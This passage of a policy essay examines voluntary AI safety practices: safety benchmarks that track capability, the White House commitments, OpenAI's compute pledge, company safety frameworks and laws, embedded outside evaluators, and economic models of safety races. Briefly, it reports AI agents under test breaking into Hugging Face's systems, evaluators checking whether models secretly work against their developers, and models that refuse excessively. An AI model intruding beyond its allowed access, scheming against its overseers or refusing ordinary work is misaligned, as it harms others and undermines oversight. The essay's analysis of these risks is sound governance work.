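The programmes probably do some good. OSHA staff spend about four days at a site before admitting it, and the site must first correct any hazards they find. Workers at one site said joining had solved several safety problems they had been complaining about for years. After the audit, OSHA's acting head ordered regional offices to tighten their procedures (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). In June 2026 the agency added two more levels of honour, Elite and Emeritus, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Realigns VPP Core Elements*. But the audit is strong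 evidence that companies can fake prestige unless someone checks closely and is willing to take the honour away.

### A presidential medal for AI safety

Arbel proposes a Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal, modelled on the Baldrige award, for breakthroughs in safety research. The White House would honour perhaps three organisations a year, and each would have to publish certain safety practices or tools. He expects companies to value the medal partly because it would help them recruit researchers, who already compete over citations and rankings.

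The publication rule is the best part of the idea, because a medal would give a company some public credit for sharing a safety method. Volvo got that credit for its seat belt without a government award, but few AI customers will notice a better method for testing models. A medal might persuade a company to publish a method it already had, though it probably wouldn't persuade one to spend $10 million on a new method.

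Three medals a year may be too many. If only six leading developers competed, each could expect one every two years, and the medal would soon mean little. Opening it to universities and small research groups would make it harder to win.

An AI safety medal would also need qualified judges. Baldrige examiners gave almost 69,000 hours in 2010, about 830 per application. An AI medal would need far fewer people, but they would have to be experts who didn't work for the competing companies, which employ many of the best candidates. Presidential politics could matter even more. President Trump would have been unlikely to give Anthropic a safety medal in 2026, the year he banned its products from federal agencies, even if its researchers had made an important discovery.

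### Safety tests that measure capability

Arbel also wants an independent body to run a public leaderboard showing which organisations solve recognised safety problems first. The obvious way to build one is with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for scoring models. The main difficulty, as Arbel himself mentions, is that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable.

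The evidence comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chatbot models a capability score based on its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single scale on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. The researchers then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability agreed with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

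Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and -100% that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
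| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | -31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | -67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | -88% |

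Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could therefore climb a leaderboard based on ETHICS or TruthfulQA by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They cite Google DeepMind, which had reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a measure of safety, although that part had a 77% correlation with capability and the test's creators had included it only for comparison.

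A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because people are better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, however its developer achieved that. The problem is crediting the developer with safety work. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good either. Their sample ranged from very small models to some of the largest open models of the time. Models from the companies at the top of a leaderboard would be much closer in capability, so differences in the companies' safety work might show up more clearly.

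Later research supports the main finding and adds a new problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. The correlation was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

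Benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. A company could be first on one bias test and near the bottom on another. Desai and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, because "bias" may cover several different things. But the scoring method also mattered. Shared use of an AI model to grade written answers predicted agreement between two benchmarks' rankings better than a shared subject did.

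BBQ again shows how a test can measure the wrong thing. In one question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ matched their results on reasoning tests better than those on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies publish with a new model.

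There is less evidence on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a catalogue of 40 agent-safety benchmarks. The catalogue's compilers ran four of the benchmarks on 12 models and found little agreement among the results. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that safety and capability are only partly correlated, and that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have. If so, a leaderboard could reward safety improvements that don't simply reflect greater capability.

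### Designing a leaderboard

A leaderboard could adjust safety scores for capability. Suppose models with a capability score of 50 typically get 60 on a safety test, and models with a capability score of 80 typically get 84. Company A's model has a capability score of 80 and gets 85 on the safety test. Company B's has a capability score of 50 and gets 70. A ranking by raw safety score puts A first, but an adjusted ranking would put B first, because B's model scores ten points above what is typical for its capability and A's scores only one point above.

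The plain ranking is more useful to somebody choosing a model, because A's model did better on the test, and the adjusted one is more useful to a government that wants to reward safety research. But the adjustment would tempt companies to do badly on capability tests to improve their position, so the leaderboard's operator would have to take capability scores from tests on which companies have commercial reasons to do well.

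Ren and colleagues prefer tests that leave capability out from the start. Their best example is calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Among chatbots, the Brier score, a common measure that combines calibration with accuracy, had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20%. Using calibration error instead of the Brier score would remove most of the problem without any adjustment.

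Another solution is to give every contestant the same model and rank them by how much safer they can make it. Nobody could then win by building a more powerful model. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to abandon such conventions when a benchmark becomes popular, but a body that ran an official contest could disqualify anyone who used a different model. This would also suit Arbel's idea of recording who solves a problem first. However, a method that works on the contest's model may not work on the much larger ones that companies sell.

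Some safety tests need to be paired with a test for the opposite failure. A model that refuses every request will get a perfect score on a test of whether it refuses dangerous ones, but it will be useless. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on tests for excessive caution. A leaderboard should count both scores, so that a company can't win just by making its model refuse more. It should also use several kinds of test for each risk, keep the questions secret, and replace them regularly, much as the insurers' institute made its braking tests harder once most cars could pass.

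Knowledge that could help someone make a weapon should have its own column. More capable models have more of this knowledge, and the same increase in capability can also make them more truthful, so averaging the two scores could hide a growing danger.

### Grading companies instead of models

A rating can also cover what a company does, including whether it lets outsiders test its models and how it responds when its staff report dangers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes such grades in its AI Safety Index. No company got better than a C+ in either of the two editions released in 2025.

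It is hard to say whether such grades change anything, because the same companies are also under pressure from legislators, customers and their own employees. The yearly reports on automatic braking probably pushed the slowest carmakers to move faster, but they measured progress towards a fixed target. A C+ for safety is a matter of judgement, so a company can dispute it or ignore it.

Companies may also find it easier to improve their grade by publishing a policy than by following one, as some chemical companies probably did under Responsible Care. A well-designed rating would give little credit for a new policy until outsiders had checked, perhaps a year later, that the company was following it.

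## AI companies' voluntary safety practices since 2023

The largest AI companies began making public safety promises in July 2023, about two and a half years before an American law first required them to publish safety policies. Their record is the most direct test of whether safety norms form in this industry before a mandate. One norm that did form was publishing a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Most leading Western developers had published one by early 2025. Companies have a much worse record on more demanding promises, such as setting aside computing power or stopping work on a dangerous model.

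### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with each other and governments, and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

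The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. But the White House created no way to check whether they did, and the wording gave them a lot of leeway. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any available at the time. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best, so the promises also covered new models from companies behind the leaders.

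In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, using the commitments' own words, and searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every test, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

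The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Scores also varied widely between practices.

| Practice | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reporting what their models can do | 16 |
| Reporting uses for which a model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
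| Testing models for every risk the commitments list | 2 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Giving trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
| Running a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helping citizens understand AI | 0 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that shared non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

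A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that the companies had published, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company might have an excellent programme against insider threats and prefer not to describe it. Still, 11 of the 16 companies got no points for protecting model weights, although each of the three measures scored was disclosed by at least one company.

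The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, according to the abstract. The results section gives 22.9%, which cannot be right, because only five companies scored above zero and none passed more than two of the three tests, so the average could not exceed 21%. The 92% average for labelling AI-made images and sound can also mislead, because half of the companies made no models that generate either and generally got the points automatically.

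It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies 41%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 45%. The two comparisons largely overlap, because the first seven signatories were the Forum's six members plus Inflection, which scored 37%. Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the early signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments. Without scores from before July 2023, nobody can tell how much the companies improved after signing.

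### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

Arbel uses another promise from July 2023 to argue that safety research needs a subsidy. He writes that OpenAI publicly committed 20% of its computing power to its safety team and later left the team with "only 1% to 2%", a figure that appears to rest on a misreading.

OpenAI had announced that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. A new Superalignment team would lead the research, though OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute. In May 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. About six people who knew the team's work told Kahn that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. By then both of its leaders had resigned, and OpenAI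 had disbanded the team.

The 1% to 2% figure probably comes from Kahn's article, but he did not report that the team received that amount. One of his sources complained that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%, and gave examples of how loosely the company could interpret its promise: 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or "1% or 2% for the first three years" and most of the total in the fourth. The team's actual share seems never to have become public.

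These readings differ by a factor of four. Suppose that OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023. At 20% a year, safety researchers would have had 20,000 chips for the whole four years, and at 5% a year only 5,000. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date. If its total later grew to a million chips, 20,000 would be 2% of them. Because the four years end in July 2027, OpenAI could leave most of the work until the last year and still claim to have kept the promise.

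In July 2024 a group of senators asked OpenAI, in a letter published on the website of Senator Schatz's office, whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. OpenAI replied that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company and that it would continue to uphold it. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) also reported OpenAI's statement that it would uphold the pledge. OpenAI was right that it had never promised all the chips to one team. But "safety" is a much broader purpose than the one it announced in 2023, and might include routine testing of new products.

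Arbel's general point holds even though the number is wrong. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it was sometimes "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), another former employee, told the Senate that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. A tax credit might have helped the leaders win the argument for more chips. But Congress would have to define safety spending much more precisely than OpenAI did, or companies could interpret the credit's terms as loosely as OpenAI could interpret its pledge.

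### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of conditional promises. If a model became able to help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

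Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy the policy and similar policies would become an industry standard or inform later laws. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, and "a few months" slightly understates the delay, since Google DeepMind's framework came out in May 2024. Still, both companies adopted their frameworks after Anthropic did, and no law required them to.

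At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments secured a commitment from 16 companies to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most serious risks below limits they had set in advance.

The deadline seems to have worked, since the slower companies acted shortly before it, as the slower carmakers did with automatic braking. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from Paris, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. However, the carmakers had to fit equipment that passed a track test, while each AI company could largely decide what its own framework required.

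### From company policy to law

California was the first state to make the norm mandatory. Its Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires a framework and, according to Mondaq, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law.

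The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. GovAI considers the companies' frameworks a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

| Voluntary practice | Earlier promise | What later rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anthropic, 2023; Seoul, 2024 | California and New York require one, and the EU code asks for one |
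| Report on a new model's uses and risks | White House, 2023 | California requires a report when a company releases the model |
| Test models by attacking them | White House, 2023 | The EU's AI Act requires it for the most capable models |
| Protect model weights | White House, 2023 | The AI Act requires adequate security, and California requires companies to describe theirs |
| Stop if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic, 2023; Seoul, 2024 | The EU code includes a version of this, but California's law does not |

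California's legislators adopted the form of the companies' policies but left most of the content to the companies. A developer decides which risks it will accept, and it can weaken its framework later as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The chemical industry's early Responsible Care codes had a similar weakness, but an AI company in California now risks a fine if it ignores its own framework.

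The frameworks probably influenced what the laws required more than whether legislators passed them. California's legislature had already approved a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, so it did not need Anthropic's example to become interested in regulating AI. But legislators meet less resistance when they require what the main developers already do. Wildeford makes the related argument that a voluntary trial shows a rule is workable before it becomes mandatory.

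### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the earlier pledge to pause training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. The new version has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them.

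Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list of safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and promises to grade its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models, which outsiders must review in certain circumstances.

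Anthropic explained that its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high. Some of the later safeguards also seemed too difficult for any single company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The federal government had also shown little interest in rules that would bind every company. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

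These are fair arguments against stopping alone, since a pause by one company might do little except send its customers to competitors. But a pledge to pause matters only when pausing is costly and rivals carry on, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as that situation approached. The policy had worked well while compliance was affordable. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls a reasonable cost. It says the policy pushed it to develop better filters than it otherwise would have. This is plausible because staff could point to a written rule they had to meet before a launch.

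Other companies had already loosened their promises. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In 2018, after staff protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped that promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics, according to Wildeford. He thinks the change may have been justified.

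California's law had never required a pause, so it did not stop Anthropic. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and can revise its Responsible Scaling Policy freely. It had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their offices and give them the same sort of access that employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

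Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. The accord has the same weakness as the 2023 commitments, because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. However, an outside assessor could at least tell the public whether a company was keeping its word.

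Anthropic acted first, in October, when it gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It withheld customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to the removals.

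Only METR has these terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators who would receive more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison overstates METR's independence and power. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, and they can call on a regulator with legal powers. METR can only publish its findings, which also makes it weaker than INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate.

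OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four assessors, set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

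The assessors can see some of what employees see, including source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

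Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but others reached a similar conclusion. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot "much more restrictive" than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors and said the pilot might well satisfy the accord, but not Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord and left out the pledge.

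The time outside investigators get on site matters as much as permission to investigate. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and another researcher investigate for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or overconfident. Four months is much better than six days, but six weeks may still be too short for an outsider to learn which questions to ask.

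By the start of December, Anthropic had largely kept its September promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had partly kept its own with four. None of these assessments appears to have produced a public report yet. The actions of the accord's other signatories are less clear.

Competition between the two companies probably explains some of this, since Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's. Arbel hopes to encourage this kind of race, and this one began without a government reward. Mowshowitz stresses that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. No law required it to act, but it was under pressure. It had signed the accord in September, and in the week of the announcement California's attorney general sued it, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" over its AI. The threat of regulation and a public scandal may have mattered more than the wish to keep up with Anthropic.

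### Whether the market rewards safer developers

Arbel hopes that customers will come to prefer AI companies known for safety, as drivers did with Volvo. There is little evidence for this, and it varies with the kind of safety a customer is buying.

Businesses have good reason to pay for reliable AI, because they lose money when a model invents figures or leaks confidential files, and they can switch suppliers if it does. Wang and colleagues think market forces explain why all 16 companies reported what their models could do. By contrast, a customer gains almost nothing when a developer stops a stranger from using its model to build a weapon, or protects the model's weights from a foreign intelligence service. Companies disclosed very little about how they protect weights. Some of that secrecy is sensible, but companies would also have little reason to disclose more if customers weren't asking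 about it.

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons show that a company may pay for safety even when it mostly protects people who aren't its customers. Anthropic adopted the filters because its own policy required them, and it wrote the policy because its leaders were worried. Volvo's president seems to have had similar motives when he fitted the three-point belt, but a government can't count on every company having such leaders.

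It is equally hard to tell whether investors reward safety. They bought Anthropic's shares in November despite its dispute with the Department of War, so a reputation for caution evidently didn't deter them. But they were also buying shares in one of the most capable AI developers, and the price doesn't show how much, if anything, they paid for its safety record. A proper test would compare developers with equally good models and different safety records, but there are too few leading developers for that.

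Insurers could reward careful AI developers by charging them lower premiums, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does with plants that get good grades. This works for losses that are common enough to price. Insurers can use claims to estimate how often chatbots give customers costly wrong answers, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Some insurers have instead asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Such exclusions give a company no reason to be careful, because they apply no matter how careful it is.

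### Voluntary practice in negligence claims

A company's voluntary safety promise can matter in court after an accident, because courts judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do. Wildeford argues that a safety practice can count as industry best practice once it is common and experts generally approve of it, even if some companies don't follow it. He draws on *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, which considers cases such as a carelessly developed AI that creates a damaging computer worm.

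On this reasoning, publishing a framework and testing models for dangerous abilities are probably common enough to influence a court, but pausing probably is not. Sixteen companies promised a version of it in Seoul, but each could set its own limits, and Anthropic's retreat makes it easier for a defendant to argue that no reasonable developer stops while its rivals continue. A company whose model weights were stolen could likewise point to the 11 companies that had published nothing about how they protected theirs.

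That defence might fail, because American courts can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable. An AI company could therefore lose even if it did as much as its competitors, particularly where a precaution was cheap and the danger well known.

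Anthropic's new policy may be useful evidence in lawsuits against AI companies, including Anthropic. Its recommendations for the industry set out what one leading developer believes would adequately manage the risks. A plaintiff could present them to a court as expert opinion on what a careful developer ought to do. Anthropic would presumably reply that it had recommended those measures for all companies together and had never said that one company could carry them out alone. Lawyers for Anthropic and its rivals may also conclude that it is safer to publish less.

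## What economic models predict when safety is voluntary

In most of the historical cases, customers, public pressure and the threat of regulation all pushed companies at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. An economic model can separate them, because a researcher can change one and hold the others fixed. But the results depend on the model's assumptions, and models of AI safety make some strong ones.

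### Why companies may do too much safety work or too little

Nikita Tsoy, a researcher at the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, uses the following example in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Several competing travel agencies buy the same AI model from one provider and use it to answer customers' questions. Sometimes the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency loses customers or pays a fine. The provider can train the model to make fewer mistakes, which helps every agency. Each agency can also do extra training with its own data, which helps only that agency.

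In symbols, what an agency spends on each unit it sells is

c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of useful safety data behind the agency's version of the model, and a is what a unit would cost if training were perfect. The parameter b determines how much imperfect training adds to that cost, and β determines how quickly more data reduces mistakes. Tsoy measures costs as a fraction of the highest price any customer would pay.

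If b is 0.4 and β is 0.5, an agency with 100 pieces of data has an accident cost of 0.4/10, or 0.04. With 400 pieces, the accident cost is 0.4/20, or 0.02. Halving it again would take 1,600 pieces in total.

An agency stops adding data when the next piece would cost more than it saves. Suppose each piece costs $1, and an agency earns $400 more whenever it cuts its unit cost by 0.01. Going from 100 pieces to 400 would cost $300 and earn the agency $800, but going on to 1,600 would cost another $1,200 and earn only $400 more. Tsoy's formula for the best amount is (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of a piece of data and A is the extra profit from cutting unit cost by 1, which is $40,000 here. In this example, the formula gives exactly 400 pieces.

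Much of that $800 comes from the agency's rivals, because an agency with lower costs can take some of their customers. When every agency invests, these gains cancel out. Suppose 14 agencies offer fairly similar services (0.7 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). If all of them go from 100 pieces to 400, each spends $300 and gains only $100. Their combined profits would be highest if they all stopped at 100, but competition drives each to 400.

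Customers benefit from this, since the agencies' lower costs reduce prices. If customers' gains count too, the best amount in this example is about 330 pieces. That figure leaves out direct harm from accidents. Including that harm would often raise the best amount, but not always, because cheaper products sell more and so cause more of the accidents that training can't prevent. Adding competitors doesn't always improve safety either, because each agency then sells less and has less to gain from cutting its costs.

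The provider, by contrast, collects too little data. Its data helps all 14 agencies, but it bargains with each one separately and keeps only part of what they gain. Its data also suits each agency's work less well than the agency's own, so Tsoy counts n pieces of it as only n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5 and a flat subscription gives the provider half of the gains, it will collect only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry while the agencies still do some training themselves. The agencies would pay for more as a group, but no single agency has a reason to pay for the others.

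This shortage makes safety more expensive, because 14 agencies each make up the difference by doing work that the provider could have done once. The chatbots become less safe only if the provider does too little after the agencies have stopped doing any training of their own.

### What audits, fines and subsidies change

Auditors could require a minimum amount of safety training in the finished chatbots. In the example, a minimum of 300 would change nothing because the agencies already choose 400, but a minimum of 500 would make them do more.

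Auditing only the provider's model might achieve less than legislators expect. If a rule raised the provider's contribution from the equivalent of 100 pieces to 300, each agency would cut its own from 300 to 100. The agencies would save money, but the chatbots would be no safer until the provider's contribution passed 400. If the requirement were too strict, the provider might leave the market.

Fines for accidents raise b, the cost of an accident. If fines doubled b, each agency would increase its safety data from 400 pieces to about 635, and accidents would fall by about 21%. The effect is modest because each further improvement takes much more data than the last.

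Subsidies make the data cheaper. A 25% tax credit for the agencies would raise the amount of data from 400 pieces to about 485 and reduce accidents by about 9%. Even if nobody relabelled other work as safety, the government would pay each agency $121 for $85 of additional spending.

A subsidy's effect also depends on who receives it. While the agencies are still training their chatbots, a modest subsidy to the provider mostly replaces work the agencies would have done. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel want their research credit to go to AI developers. In Tsoy's model, that would make products safer only where customers had stopped doing their own safety work. Elsewhere, it could still save money by reducing duplication.

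Moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider would make no difference, because the provider would raise its fees to cover it. This assumes that everyone can pay what they owe, which may not be true after a very large accident.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The formula describes frequent, fairly small errors that cost the agency money and decline steadily with more data. Tsoy also assumes that AI doesn't let one agency drive the others out of business, that safety training never makes a model less useful, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

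Changing the assumptions can change the policy advice. Tsoy mentions an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, in which weak regulation could backfire. Tsoy finds no such effect with several competing firms and a different cost formula. Both models are reasonable, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either result.

### Pledges in a race between developers

Developers may also skip precautions because they are racing each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams competing to build a valuable AI system. Taking precautions makes a team spend more and work more slowly, but a team that skips them may have a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

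Suppose two teams are racing for a prize worth 100. A team that skips precautions moves s times as fast as a careful one but has a chance p of disaster, where s is 1.5 and p is 60%. If both teams are careful, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 50.

If only one team is careful, the other is sure to win. The model counts rewards per unit of time, so finishing 1.5 times as fast makes the prize worth 150, and a 40% chance of keeping it is worth 60. The careful team gets almost nothing. If both teams skip precautions, each can expect only 30. Both would therefore do better if they were both careful, but each is tempted to cut corners. (These figures ignore the cost of precautions and income during the race, which are small compared with the prize.)

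Han and colleagues find this conflict whenever p, the chance of disaster, is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, that range is 33% to 78%. Above 78%, the teams learn to take precautions without any rules. Below 33%, both teams do better on average if they skip precautions. At 30%, for example, each would expect a payoff of 52.5 instead of 50.

A blanket penalty would slow down any team that skipped precautions. It can help when the risk is between 33% and 78%, but below 33% it discourages risk-taking that benefits both teams, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator may not know how dangerous a new technology is until people are using it widely, so it can't easily limit the penalty to cases where it helps.

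This argument makes the very optimistic assumption that a disaster harms only the team that causes it. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, the same reasoning would make skipping precautions worthwhile for society only when the risk was below about 3%. For technologies that could badly hurt outsiders, a blanket penalty would do much less harm than the model suggests.

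Han and colleagues propose letting teams choose whether to accept the penalty. Before the race, each team can pledge to take precautions throughout. The pledge takes effect only if both teams make it. It is then binding, unlike most of the promises AI companies have made since 2023. A team that refuses can take risks without punishment. This gives the teams five possible strategies.

| Makes the pledge? | What the team does |
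|---|---|
| Yes | Is careful if the other team also pledged, and otherwise takes risks |
| Yes | Does the same, and punishes a partner that breaks the pledge |
| Yes | Breaks the pledge and takes risks |
| No | Is careful anyway |
| No | Takes risks openly |

In a simulation of 100 teams, teams tended to copy whichever strategies were earning the most. When the risk was low, most teams refused the pledge and took risks openly. At intermediate risks, the most common strategy was to pledge, keep the promise and punish any team that broke it. When the risk was high, teams were careful without a pledge.

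In the 60% example, this works because a team that refuses to pledge can no longer take advantage of a careful rival. The rival will skip precautions too, and each will expect 30. If both pledge and keep their word, each expects 50. But a team that pledges and then cheats could expect 60, so there must be a penalty for breaking the pledge.

In one scenario, the penalty reduced the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the careful team's from 1 to 0.7, so the careful team could still win. When punishment slowed both teams by the same amount, some teams went on cheating. Results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalty.

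Real AI companies would find this difficult to arrange. They would have to detect a broken pledge during the race, although most safety work happens out of sight, and they would need a lawful way to slow a competitor down. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts or damaging the cheat's reputation. A contract seems more promising, if somebody could inspect both companies and competition law allowed the agreement.

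### Voluntary action to forestall a law

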